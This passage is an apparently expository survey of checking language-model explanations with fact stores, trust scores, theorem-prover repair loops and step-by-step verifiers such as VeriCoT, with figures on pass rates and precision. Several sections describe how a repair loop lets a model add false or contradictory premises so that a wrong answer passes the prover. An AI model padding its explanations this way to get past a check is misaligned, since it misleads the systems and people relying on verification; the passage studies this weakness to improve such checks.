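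Most stores contain few negative facts because there are almost endlessly many, such as that Curie was not Australian, Peruvian or Norwegian. According to Wikidata's glossary, editors can enter "no value" to record that an item has nothing to list under a property, but someone has to think of adding it.

One compromise is to assume that if a store lists any value for a relation, it lists all of them. This works well for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one, but it fails for Curie's citizenships if the store lists only one of them. KEA Explain has a similar weakness, because it can treat (Curie, citizen of, France) and (Curie, citizen of, Poland) as conflicting when they agree in two parts and differ in the third, even though both can be true.

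Recording which lists are complete is safer. If the store marks its list of Curie's doctoral students as complete, a program can reject any other name. Recording totals also helps. If the store records that Curie won 37 awards but lists only two, a program can calculate that 35 are missing and should not reject a claim about another award.

The limb rule is harder to check than a claim about Curie because it is a general statement, while a knowledge graph mostly holds facts about particular things. To contradict it, a program needs a counterexample:

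- **Wikidata** exposes the false rule only if an editor has recorded that snakes lack limbs, and the program can interpret that entry. Their classification as tetrapods is not enough.
- **An ontology** exposes it if it has an axiom about the limbs of snakes, whales or another exception.
- **A source document** exposes it if it describes snakes as limbless. A document about snake venom probably would not help, and the schoolbook sentence that all tetrapods have four limbs would confirm the error.
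- **Hand-written rules** expose it only if their author foresaw the mistake.
- **A model-made store** may contain the right fact in an unusable form. An entry on snakes in GPTKB gives their leg colour as "absent". A person would conclude that snakes have no legs, but a program would need a rule connecting leg colour with the number of limbs. The same entry gives the reticulated python as the snake's "largest city" and the dragon as a notable species.

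When the store doesn't cover a statement, the result depends on whether the system accepts or rejects it. Suppose 90 of 100 statements are true, and the store gives the right verdict on 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones but has nothing on the rest. A system that accepts statements the store doesn't cover passes all 90 true statements and 4 false ones. A system that rejects them passes no false statements but only 54 true ones. Losing the other 36 true statements matters because correct messages help the receiving model.

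A system can also return a separate verdict of "not found" and pass the statement on with a warning. Such warnings did little in the tests by Gong and colleagues, so the verdict is probably more useful as a signal to search elsewhere. In *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (2026), Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose proposed searching several knowledge graphs, starting with specialist ones, and marking a claim as uncertain if the graphs lack the relevant fact or contradict each other. They had not yet built the system.

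### Weighting facts by their source

When sources disagree, a program needs some way to choose between them. Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, give each stored fact a trust score based on five signals. These are a valid digital signature, the source's reputation, how recent the fact is, how fully its origin is documented, and how many independent sources confirm it. Each signal sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the score is their weighted average:

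w = Σ αᵢ sᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and in the tests each was 0.2. For the claim that aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a signed entry from the World Health Organization scored 0.765, and an unsigned one from Wikidata scored 0.402.

The system compares the highest score among the facts that support a claim with the highest among those that oppose it. It verifies the claim if the supporting score is above 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3, and declares it false in the reverse case. Otherwise the verdict is "indeterminate". Because only the highest score on each side counts, many poor sources cannot outweigh a good one. For the claim that NSAIDs are safe for patients with chronic kidney disease, a supporting fact from a health blog scored 0.244 and an opposing fact from the European Medicines Agency scored 0.739, so the system declared the claim false.

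Farrugia and Dingli ran 50 medical claims against a store of 98 facts. The system verified 30, declared one false and left 19 indeterminate. They bypassed the translation step by supplying the correct formulas themselves, and they set the sources' reputations by hand. They did not measure how many verdicts were correct. All 12 conditional claims, such as rules about which patients should avoid a drug, came out indeterminate because the store had no facts about groups of patients. This is a serious gap for checking explanations, which often depend on such rules.

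A trust score also measures the standing of a source more than the truth of a fact. With equal weights, a signed, recent and fully documented fact scores 0.6 even if its source has no reputation and nobody else confirms it. That score is enough to verify a claim if nothing in the store contradicts the fact. A model's output could meet these conditions too, since a signature shows only who issued a fact.

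### When a model supplies the facts

Suppose GPT-5.1 writes an explanation and a program checks it against GPTKB 2.0. GPT-5.1 also supplied the triples in that store. Only 2% of the sampled triples are false, but the store's errors are likely to be the ones that GPT-5.1 makes in its explanations. If the model has learned the limb rule, it may write the rule into both the store and the explanation. The error then passes the check and reaches the receiving model as a verified premise. Checking against a store with more errors but a different origin might catch more of the model's mistakes.

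The premises that *VeriCoT* draws from common sense carry the same risk. A written store at least lets people or programs inspect the facts beforehand. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) introduces a tool for building such stores on any topic. The paper describes them as a way to examine a model's beliefs, including false ones, and says that validating them requires external evidence.

A program could gather some of that evidence. Hu and colleagues had an automated system with web search check 1,000 triples from GPTKB 2.0. It rated 92.8% of them true, close to the human checkers' figure. A store could admit only triples that pass such a check and keep the supporting web page as a reference. The store's quality would then depend on the pages and on the model that reads them.

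### Putting a model inside the logic

A model's facts may also contradict one another, and in ordinary logic a contradiction lets you prove any statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a *paraconsistent* logic, which prevents this.

Any such logic needs an *interpretation function*, which assigns truth values to the simplest statements, such as FourLimbs(Monty) for a snake called Monty. Usually the person who sets up the problem defines this function. Allen and colleagues instead use a language model, asking it separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it.

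| | Cannot refute | Refutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifies** | true | contradictory |
| **Cannot verify** | unknown | false |

In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The system asks each question several times and permanently stores the majority answer, so that a truth value can't change during a proof.

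Allen and colleagues tested only the model's verdicts and had not yet built the complete reasoner. Three large models, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. They gave a definite verdict of true or false on just under 60% of the pairs. On those pairs, the F1 scores for true and false answers averaged 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA. When the models had to give a single verdict on every pair, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.66. About 30% of the pairs came out as contradictory, so the choice of logic matters in practice. These models are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better.

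The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. A proof system is *sound* if it derives only conclusions that follow from the premises, and *complete* if it can derive all of them. Write Γ for a set of premises, φ for a conclusion, and ⊢ for "a proof exists". Allen and colleagues show that

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ

whichever truth values the model supplies, and that the converse holds when φ follows from Γ under every such assignment. The reason is that the rules of proof depend on how words such as "and" and "not" combine truth values, regardless of where those values come from. A set of values from a language model is just another interpretation, and earlier theorems about the logic already cover all interpretations.

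The guarantee therefore covers the steps from premises to conclusion but not the model's verdicts on the premises. If the model refutes FourLimbs(Monty) and verifies that Monty is a tetrapod, the reasoner has a counterexample to the limb rule. If the model instead verifies FourLimbs(Monty), the reasoner draws valid inferences from a false fact, and the error enters every later proof that uses the stored verdict.

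## Proving and repairing a whole explanation

An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still not support its answer. Looking up each statement in a fact store won't reveal this, but a theorem prover can, because it checks whether the answer follows from the statements taken together. Explanation-Refiner, the 2024 system introduced earlier, also has a language model rewrite explanations that fail this check until the prover finds a proof. This fixes many explanations that only left out something obvious. But the model can also fill a gap with a false premise, because the prover doesn't check whether premises are true.

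### One round of the loop

The system that Quan and colleagues built starts from a premise, a hypothesis and the sentences of an explanation. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model translates each explanation sentence into an axiom, and turns the premise and hypothesis into a theorem for Isabelle to prove.
2. Isabelle checks the syntax. If it reports an error, such as a missing bracket or an undefined name, the model corrects the formulas, up to three times.
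3. The model sketches a proof in ordinary language, notes which sentences it needs, and then writes the proof as formal steps.
4. Isabelle checks these steps. If they all hold, the system accepts the explanation and stops.
5. If a step fails, or Isabelle takes longer than 65 seconds, the system removes sentences the proof didn't use. The model then gets the error message, the failed step and the sentences behind it, and rewrites the explanation.

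The next round translates the new explanation from scratch. The system gives up after ten rounds of repair.

### Playing the violin as an event

The snake example needed only properties such as Snake(x), but "A woman is playing a violin" also has a verb that relates the woman to the violin. The obvious formula is Playing(x, y). The premise in this example also puts the woman in front of a turquoise background. Adding a third variable for the background gives Playing(x, y, z), which a prover treats as a different predicate with no connection to Playing(x, y).

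Event semantics avoids this problem by treating the playing as a thing in its own right, an event e, and attaching the participants to it one at a time:

∃x ∃y ∃e (Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y))

There is a woman x, a violin y and an event of playing e. The *agent* of the event is whoever performs it, and the *patient* is whatever undergoes it. Linguists call this style neo-Davidsonian, after the philosopher Donald Davidson. A formula in this style can also relate two events, such as the eating and the hunting in "a wolf eating a sheep is an example of a predator hunting prey".

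The full premise adds Smiling(x), Background(z), Turquoise(z) and InFrontOf(x, z). The explanation supplies one axiom:

∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))

The goal, "A woman is playing an instrument", is the formula for the violin with Instrument(y) in place of Violin(y).

In the proof, Isabelle first drops the smile and the background, since a statement joined by "and" entails each of its parts. It then applies the axiom to y to derive that the violin is an instrument. The woman, the instrument and the event now match the goal, which requires at least one such trio, so the explanation passes without repair.

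### What a repair adds

In one e-SNLI example, a woman looks through a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. The first repair split this into two general facts, that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. The proof still failed because nothing connected looking through an album with being "with" a book. It succeeded after the second repair added that a woman looking through a photo album is with a book.

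The new sentence is true, but so specific to this case that it almost restates the inference. A repair in QASC was more informative. The hypothesis was that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids, but the explanation mentioned only an envelope. The model added that an envelope is a type of coating, a fact general enough to use elsewhere.

Some repairs change only the wording. In one example, a premise described a bartender "dressed" in black, but the explanation's rule was about people "wearing" black. Isabelle treated the two verbs as unrelated, and the proof succeeded once the model changed "wearing" to "dressed". A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the sending model reasoned badly.

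### A better search for proofs

Explanation-Refiner has the language model write the proof, so a round can also fail because the model wrote a bad proof for a good explanation. Faithful-Refiner, the 2025 successor, first uses Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends the theorem to several automated provers, and asks the model for a proof only if the provers don't find one.

In that case the model first lists the basic propositions in the explanation and how they are related. A program called SymPy then derives further consequences. For example, "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, kids cannot play outside" together imply that kids can't play outside when it rains. The model uses these relations to outline a proof, and the automated provers try to complete each step. A step they can't complete shows where a premise is missing.

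Faithful-Refiner also has the model work out the grammar of each sentence before translating it, which helps the model distinguish agents from patients. After a successful proof, the system keeps only the sentences that the proof used. This gives the receiving model a little extra protection, because the system doesn't pass on false statements that the proof didn't use.

The table shows the percentage of explanations with a proof before repair and after up to ten rounds of repair. Each dataset contributed 100 explanations written by people.

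| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 (2024 study) | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o (2025 study) | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 (2025 study) | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o (2025 study) | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 (2025 study) | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

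The fairest comparison tests both systems with the same model in the same study. With DeepSeek-V3, the new design gained 26 points on e-SNLI, 52 on QASC and 42 on WorldTree. Comparing across the two studies is less reliable, since Explanation-Refiner did worse with GPT-4o in 2025 than with the older GPT-4 in 2024.

The new design also needs fewer calls to the language model. With DeepSeek-V3, a successful repair on e-SNLI took about 10 calls instead of 28. On WorldTree it took 25 instead of 43, which is still a lot for one explanation.

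Quan and colleagues found that the low starting rates often came from syntax errors in the translation, so they don't mean that people had written bad explanations. Translation also held back the weaker models. When GPT-4 took over the translation from Llama2-70b, which still did the other steps, the pass rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%.

### Long explanations and detailed feedback

Pass rates fall as explanations get longer. An e-SNLI explanation has one sentence, a QASC explanation usually has two, and a WorldTree explanation has between one and 16. Each sentence is another chance for the translation to go wrong. If each sentence independently had a 90% chance of being translated into a usable form, all the sentences in a 16-sentence explanation would be usable only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The prover also has to connect the sentences. If one mentions a forest fire and another a wildfire,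 it needs a further axiom to link the two terms.

Repairing long explanations also depends more on detailed feedback. Quan and colleagues tested this by telling the model only whether the explanation was provable, without showing it the failed step. With GPT-4o, Faithful-Refiner's pass rate fell by 6 points on e-SNLI, 23 on QASC and 39 on WorldTree (from 56% to 17%). With DeepSeek-V3, it fell by 9, 21 and 32 points. Seeing the failed step helps less when the explanation is one sentence, because the model has only one place to look for the fault.

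Removing the quantifier check described earlier hardly changed the pass rate. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose by 1 point on e-SNLI and 3 on QASC, and fell by 3 on WorldTree. Yet people who inspected the formulas found more wrong quantifiers when the check was removed. The pass rate can miss these errors because an axiom that claims too much often works as well in a proof as a correct one, and sometimes better.

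### What a high pass rate leaves open

One of the proofs that Faithful-Refiner accepted shows how loose an axiom can be. The hypothesis was "A forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland". The first attempt failed, and the model added that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire. The proof then went through, with the help of the sentence "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment". The model had translated that sentence as:

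∀x ∀y ∀z (NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → ∃e (Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)))

The axiom drops the word "can" and doesn't require the animal or the disaster to be in the environment. It therefore implies that a flood in Bangladesh makes every animal leave the Sahara, even animals that don't live there. The English sentence is true, so a receiving model that reads it learns nothing false. But the proof doesn't show that a statement about what disasters *can* do supports one about what a fire *would* do.

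The human check of Explanation-Refiner was more reassuring. Only about 2% of the QASC explanations that passed contained a false statement, and none did in the other two datasets. The raters also looked for trivial explanations, which become valid by repeating or paraphrasing the premise and hypothesis. They found few overall and none in e-SNLI, but more in WorldTree, where the explanations are longest.

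Results on these datasets probably overstate how well the method works in general. The datasets cover everyday situations and school science, where a language model can supply most of the missing links. In a specialist field, the links it supplies may be less reliable. The repairs also started from human-written explanations, and in the multiple-choice sets every hypothesis came from the correct answer. If the premise and the hypothesis are both true, there is usually a true statement that connects them, and the model has a good chance of finding it.

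### When the answer is wrong

True statements never entail a false one, so if the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, any explanation that makes the entailment valid must contain at least one false statement. If the translation is faithful, every successful repair of a wrong answer therefore passes on a falsehood. We can't infer anything about these cases from the 2% error rate.

Suppose a sending model answers that snakes have four limbs and explains only that snakes are tetrapods, which is true. The prover can't derive "four limbs" from "tetrapod", so the system reports the failed step and prompts the model to repair the explanation. The natural repair is to add "All tetrapods have four limbs". The proof now succeeds, but the receiving model gets a false general rule that wasn't in the original explanation.

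Faithful-Refiner has some protection against this. The quantifier check might change "all tetrapods" to "some tetrapods", and the proof would fail again. A strong model might also detect that the answer is wrong and refuse to defend it. But the loop allows the model up to ten attempts to find a premise that makes the proof succeed, and its instructions are to repair the explanation while keeping the hypothesis fixed.

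How much damage this does depends on how often wrong answers get through. Let c be the share of the sending model's answers that are correct. Let r be the pass rate for explanations of correct answers, and w the pass rate for explanations of wrong ones. The *precision* of the check is the share of accepted explanations whose answer is correct:

precision = c·r / (c·r + (1 − c)·w)

If c is 0.8 and r is 0.9, precision is 92% when w is 0.3 and 80% when w is 0.9, which is the same as with no check. The studies of Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner measure only r.

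Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring w in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models cause-and-effect questions with two possible answers, and asked them to write an explanation for each answer. GPT-3.5 translated the explanations into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver looked for a proof.

The models produced provable explanations for right and wrong answers at similar rates. Picking answers by whether their explanations had a proof gave the right one only 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are old, and newer ones might be less likely to argue for a wrong answer. But the experiment had no repair loop, which would have given explanations for wrong answers more chances to pass.

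Other features of the explanations were more informative. On average, explanations of wrong answers introduced 10% more new concepts, contained more hedging words such as "probably", and needed proofs that were 6% longer. A score that combined these features with provability and the strength of each step picked the right answer 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% for people. The score isn't fully unsupervised, because Dalal and colleagues set its weights using examples with known answers.

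This suggests two precautions for a repair loop that take little extra work. The loop could run the same number of repairs on the competing answers, and treat a proof as uninformative if a competitor gets one too. It could also list the premises that the repairs added and check them against the fact store first, because a wrong answer would need false support from them. *PEIRCE* (2025) provides software for combining a prover with other critics in one loop, which would make these precautions easier to add.

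*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also applies the loop to guesses that may be wrong. Language models played a game in which five players share a secret word and a sixth, the spy, has a different one. Each player describes its word, and the group votes on who the spy is. One type of player used Isabelle to test the others' descriptions against its own word and to revise its guess about the opposing side's word. As the spy, it won 17% of its games, compared with about 14% for players that reasoned about hidden roles without a prover. The prover seems to help, but the win rate doesn't show how often the prover accepted a wrong guess.

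### Contradictory axioms

A repair can also succeed by introducing a contradiction. Take Monty the snake and these four statements: Monty is a snake, snakes are tetrapods, all tetrapods have four limbs, and no snake has four limbs. They entail both that Monty has four limbs and that Monty doesn't. Any other conclusion now follows in two steps:

1. Monty has four limbs, so either Monty has four limbs or Paris is in Italy.
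2. Monty doesn't have four limbs, so Paris is in Italy.

Each step is valid in ordinary logic, and any other statement could replace "Paris is in Italy". A loop that stops at the first proof is especially vulnerable, because each repair can add a premise that contradicts an earlier one, which guarantees that the proof will succeed.

Faithful-Refiner guards against this with the test described earlier, in which the prover tries to derive "False" from the axioms and the premise. If the prover succeeds, the model revises the axioms. The test needs the premise because the rules about snakes contradict each other only if there is a snake, such as Monty.

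The test still misses many errors. It looks for contradictions only within the explanation, so the limb rule passes if nothing else there conflicts with it. Adding the relevant entries from the fact store to the axioms would extend the test to known facts. The search may also fail to find a proof of "False" because it ran out of time. When the test does find a contradiction, the model might delete the true statement that no snake has four limbs and keep the false rule.

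### Choosing the logic

Both systems use first-order logic, the kind with "for all" and "there is". It has no built-in way to express duties. From "you are obliged to submit the assignment", most people would conclude that you are permitted to submit it, but a first-order prover needs an extra axiom for that step. A *modal logic* adds operators for notions like obligation and possibility. In the modal logic KD, the step is part of the logic:

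Oφ → Pφ

where O means "it is obligatory that" and P means "it is permitted that".

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) changed the logic inside Faithful-Refiner and kept the rest of the loop. They compared first-order logic with KD and two *conditional* logics, DDLE and DDL_CJ, which can express duties that apply only in certain circumstances. DDLE ranks possible situations from best to worst, so it can describe what someone should do after breaking an earlier duty. DDL_CJ also separates what ought to happen ideally from what ought to happen in the actual situation.

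The tests used 103 examples and up to three rounds of repair. The table shows the percentage of examples that ended with a proof, first for a DeepSeek model and then for GPT-4o.

| Logic | Common sense (10 examples) | Bioethics (47 examples) | All 103 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 90 / 80 | 15 / 13 | 43 / 40 |
| KD | 70 / 50 | 68 / 77 | 77 / 78 |
| DDLE | 70 / 60 | 53 / 38 | 60 / 51 |
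| DDL_CJ | 40 / 50 | 66 / 83 | 61 / 75 |

First-order logic did best on common sense, though a single example there changes the score by 10 points. It did very badly on bioethics. No single logic suits every explanation, so a general system would need some way to choose a logic for each one.

Part of KD's advantage may come from its coarser translation. The first-order version splits a sentence into events and participants, while the KD version turns a whole action, such as "you stop the car", into a single letter, so fewer details have to match for a proof to succeed. But the KD version has no "for all", so it would reduce the limb rule to one letter, and the prover could not apply the rule to Monty.

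A logic that makes proofs easier doesn't make their conclusions more trustworthy. In one bioethics example, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, a refusal is normally a reason not to treat, but this patient isn't competent to decide, so only the benefit of the treatment counts.

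Only DDL_CJ led to a proof. The model had added a rule that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous, which settles the moral question. If the hypothesis had been that you should respect the refusal, the model could have added a rule with the opposite priority. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are interested in what explains a decision, "whatever the decision is". So when models pass explanations to each other, a proof about what someone ought to do depends heavily on who supplied the rules.

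The logic itself can also contain assumptions that a fact store never checks. KD rules out conflicting duties, so an explanation in which someone is obliged both to do something and not to do it counts as contradictory, even though many people would say such dilemmas are real.

### Rules with exceptions

The limb rule is a reasonable rule of thumb that someone has stated too strongly. First-order logic can weaken it with an explicit exception:

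∀x (Tetrapod(x) ∧ ¬Exception(x) → FourLimbs(x))

In the study by Farjami and colleagues, repairs with first-order logic tended to take this form. For the feverish patient, the model added that the refusal is a reason not to treat "unless the refusal is made without mental competence". But a first-order prover cannot apply such a rule without proof that the case is not an exception, and explanations rarely state this. A repair loop might then add that snakes are not exceptions, which brings the original error back.

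*Defeasible* logics instead apply a rule by default and withdraw the conclusion if they find evidence of an exception. A new premise can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in first-order logic. For example, the system concludes that Monty has four limbs because Monty is a tetrapod, then withdraws that conclusion when it finds the fact that snakes have no limbs. If the fact store has nothing on the limbs of snakes, the wrong conclusion stands. The system can still mark it as provisional, and a receiving model gets "tetrapods normally have four limbs", which is much less harmful than the strict rule.

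Farjami and colleagues did not test any default logics. In *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, Galitsky (2026) tried defeasible rules as a check on model answers. Each fact and rule has a label with information such as its source, time and probability. Under one rule, an infection leads to complications in a patient with a weakened immune system, but preventive treatment can defeat that rule. The system flags an answer if the estimated probability that the rules defeat it is above 0.9.

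On three benchmarks, the full system had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.69, while ordinary logic programming had 0.62, 0.57 and 0.58. On a fourth, of patients' descriptions of their symptoms, the full system scored slightly lower, at 0.33 against 0.39. All these results are weak evidence, because each benchmark had 1,000 question-and-answer pairs but only about 20 errors. Galitsky created those errors by adding randomly chosen details that didn't fit, and the errors models make on their own are usually more plausible.

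### True conclusions that mislead

Even a proof from true premises can produce a misleading sentence. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a store whose only fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true if one side is. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, which nothing in the store supports.

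The word "if" causes similar trouble. In first-order logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. With the same store, a prover would therefore verify the claim that if tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market, even with no information about French goods.

Chan and colleagues focus on human readers but also cite evidence that language models share many human habits of reasoning. A receiving model could therefore draw the same unsupported conclusions from a sentence that passed the check. The researchers suggest asking a language model to list what readers would probably infer from a claim, testing each inference against the store, and scoring the claim by the share of inferences that can be proved. They have not tested the idea, and the model might list inferences that nobody would draw. Harmless claims could also score lower. For example, most people who read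 that a central bank may raise interest rates infer that it may also not raise them, which doesn't follow in standard modal logic.

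## Checking reasoning one step at a time against its sources

A proof of a whole explanation shows that the answer follows from the premises, but not where the premises came from. *VeriCoT*, the step-by-step checker, looks for a source for everything the reasoning relies on. It doesn't need the correct answer, because it checks the steps the sending model wrote and treats the answer as the last step.

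### The algorithm

The system splits the reasoning into steps, C₁ to Cₙ, and keeps a set K of established statements, which starts out empty. It then takes each step Cᵢ in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula Fᵢ. If the step doesn't fit the system's logic, or syntax errors persist after several attempts, the system labels it *untranslatable* and moves on.
2. Z3 tests whether K ⊨ ¬Fᵢ, which would mean that the established statements rule the step out. If they do, the system labels the step *contradictory* and keeps it out of K.
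3. Z3 tests whether K ⊨ Fᵢ. If so, the step follows from what came before. It passes, and Fᵢ joins K.
4. If K neither entails the step nor rules it out, a language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. The system translates them, drops any that contradict K, and joins the rest into one formula, Pᵢ.
5. Z3 tests whether K ∪ {Pᵢ} ⊨ Fᵢ. If so, the step passes. If not, the system labels it *ungrounded*.

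A chain of reasoning passes only if every step passes. If a chain has five steps and each independently has a 76% chance of passing, the whole chain has only about a 25% chance.

When translating a step, the model first tries to use only predicates from earlier steps, and adds new ones if those aren't enough. This makes it less likely that one step uses FourLimbs and the next uses HasFourLegs for the same property.

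The published algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to K, along with its premises, so later steps can pass by relying on it. This does no harm if the system discards every chain with a failed step, but if it forwards individual steps, some of those marked as passed may depend on one that failed. *LogicTrack* (2026) instead goes back to the first failed step, so that the rest of the reasoning doesn't build on it.

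### Charlie's benefits

The paper's main example is the question of whether Charlie, a child born in 2005 who lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The sending model answers in four steps.

| Step | Premise the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
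| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies. | None | Earlier steps |

In the second step, the formula is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. K contains Charlie's birth year but nothing about ages, so the model proposes the premise

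∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

The step now follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step is weaker than the rule in the document, because anyone 18 or younger is also under 21. The last step requires no additional information.

If the last step had been that Charlie does not qualify, Z3 would have found it inconsistent with K, and the system would have labelled the step contradictory. If the document had contained no rule about benefits, the third step would have been ungrounded.

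Suppose instead that the second step had been that Charlie is at most 15. According to the paper, the system would report a contradiction, but the formulas don't support this. A ten-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18, so the two statements can both be true, and the correct label is "ungrounded". To derive a contradiction, the system would also need a premise about the minimum age, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

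The chain fails under either label. But an ungrounded step is added to K, so the last two steps would still pass and the final answer would still be right.

### Who checks the premises

If a model proposed the premise that the sky is purple, Z3 would accept any step that follows from it. *VeriCoT* therefore has an optional check in which a language model judges the premises. The judge decides whether the document supports the premises taken from it, and whether commonsense premises are acceptable in context.

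The check is therefore only partly symbolic. Language models translate the steps, propose the premises and judge them, while the solver handles the inferences in between. The solver is probably the most dependable part. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which describes a different system, rechecked 6,129 responses to logic problems with two other solvers and Isabelle, and still found the improvements it had measured with Z3.

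The researchers tested *VeriCoT* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of artificial facts and rules, such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit". BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts. SARA, part of the LegalBench collection, has questions about tax law. The table shows the percentage of premises that the judge approved.

| Judge's verdict | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
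|---|---|---|---|
| Document premise has support in the text | 96.4 | 87.3 | 93.5 |
| Commonsense premise is acceptable | 90.5 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Commonsense premise is necessary for the step | 77.4 | 81.1 | 77.0 |

These scores are high, but a model assigned them, not people. On BioASQ, even the model found no support in the source text for about one in eight of the premises supposedly taken from that text.

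The system can also label a claim about the law as common sense. In one SARA question, Alice had paid Bob for agricultural labor, and the model had to decide whether a section of the tax code applied. The reference text said that the section applies to agricultural labor. The system added, as common sense, that the section covers anyone who performs such labor, which settles the question.

A premise can also repeat the step it is meant to support, as in Charlie's first step, and it then entails the step automatically. If the limb rule were added as common sense in this way, only the judge would be likely to stop it.

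### How many answers pass

The researchers compared *VeriCoT* with three alternatives. The first was Explanation-Refiner, adapted to use the question as the premise, the steps as the explanation and the model's own answer as the hypothesis. The second was a simpler method that translated the steps directly and tested inferences for entailment, but tested factual steps only for consistency. The third was *VeriCoT* without the ability to add premises. Each table cell gives the pass rate and then the precision, in percent.

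| Method | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8 / 83.3 | 1.5 / 80.0 | 6.8 / 92.0 |
| Direct translation | 10.0 / 96.1 | 5.9 / 72.2 | 4.8 / 94.1 |
| *VeriCoT* without added premises | 3.3 / 100 | 2.9 / 57.1 | 0.6 / 50.0 |
| *VeriCoT* | 45.2 / 94.1 | 25.3 / 84.3 | 15.2 / 87.0 |
| Accuracy of all answers, with no check | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

The full system passes far more answers than the others, mainly because it adds the many premises that people and models leave unstated. Its precision is not always the highest, but some of the competing figures are based on very few answers. Explanation-Refiner passed about five of the 340 BioASQ answers, and the version without added premises passed about two of the 367 SARA answers.

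The system's precision is only slightly higher than the accuracy of the unchecked answers. Of 1,000 unchecked answers to BioASQ questions, 814 would be correct and 186 wrong. The system would pass 253 of them, about 213 correct and 40 wrong, and hold back about 600 correct answers. Wrong answers would fall only from 18.6% to 15.7% of what the receiving model gets.

| Per 1,000 answers | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
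|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 425 | 213 | 132 |
| Wrong and passed | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct but held back | 333 | 601 | 668 |
| Wrong and held back | 215 | 146 | 180 |
| Share of wrong answers before → after | 24.2% → 5.9% | 18.6% → 15.7% | 20.0% → 13.0% |

These figures also include the pass rate for wrong answers, which the studies of Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner did not measure. On ProofWriter, 56% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones pass, so the check separates them well. On BioASQ, the rates are 26% and 21%, so a wrong answer is nearly as likely to pass as a correct one.

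The BioASQ improvement may even be due to chance. About 86 answers passed, and 13 or 14 of them were wrong. If the system had picked 86 answers at random, about 16 would have been wrong. On ProofWriter, about 11 of the 181 answers that passed were wrong, compared with the 44 expected from random picks.

The difference between the datasets probably comes from how they define a correct answer. In ProofWriter, a correct answer follows from the listed facts and rules, which is what Z3 tests, and the sentences are short and regular, so they are easy to translate. BioASQ counts an answer as correct if it matches the judgment of biomedical experts. To prove an answer there, the system has to turn loosely worded abstracts into strict rules and fill the gaps with common sense, and it can often do the same for a wrong answer.

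### Pass rate against precision

A stricter check should pass fewer answers but make fewer mistakes, as long as correct answers are more likely to pass it than wrong ones. This held on ProofWriter. Without added premises, the system passed only 3.3% of answers, and all of them were correct. Allowing premises raised the pass rate to 45.2% and lowered precision to 94.1%. On BioASQ, the version without added premises passed 2.9% of answers, and only 57.1% of those were correct, though that is about ten answers.

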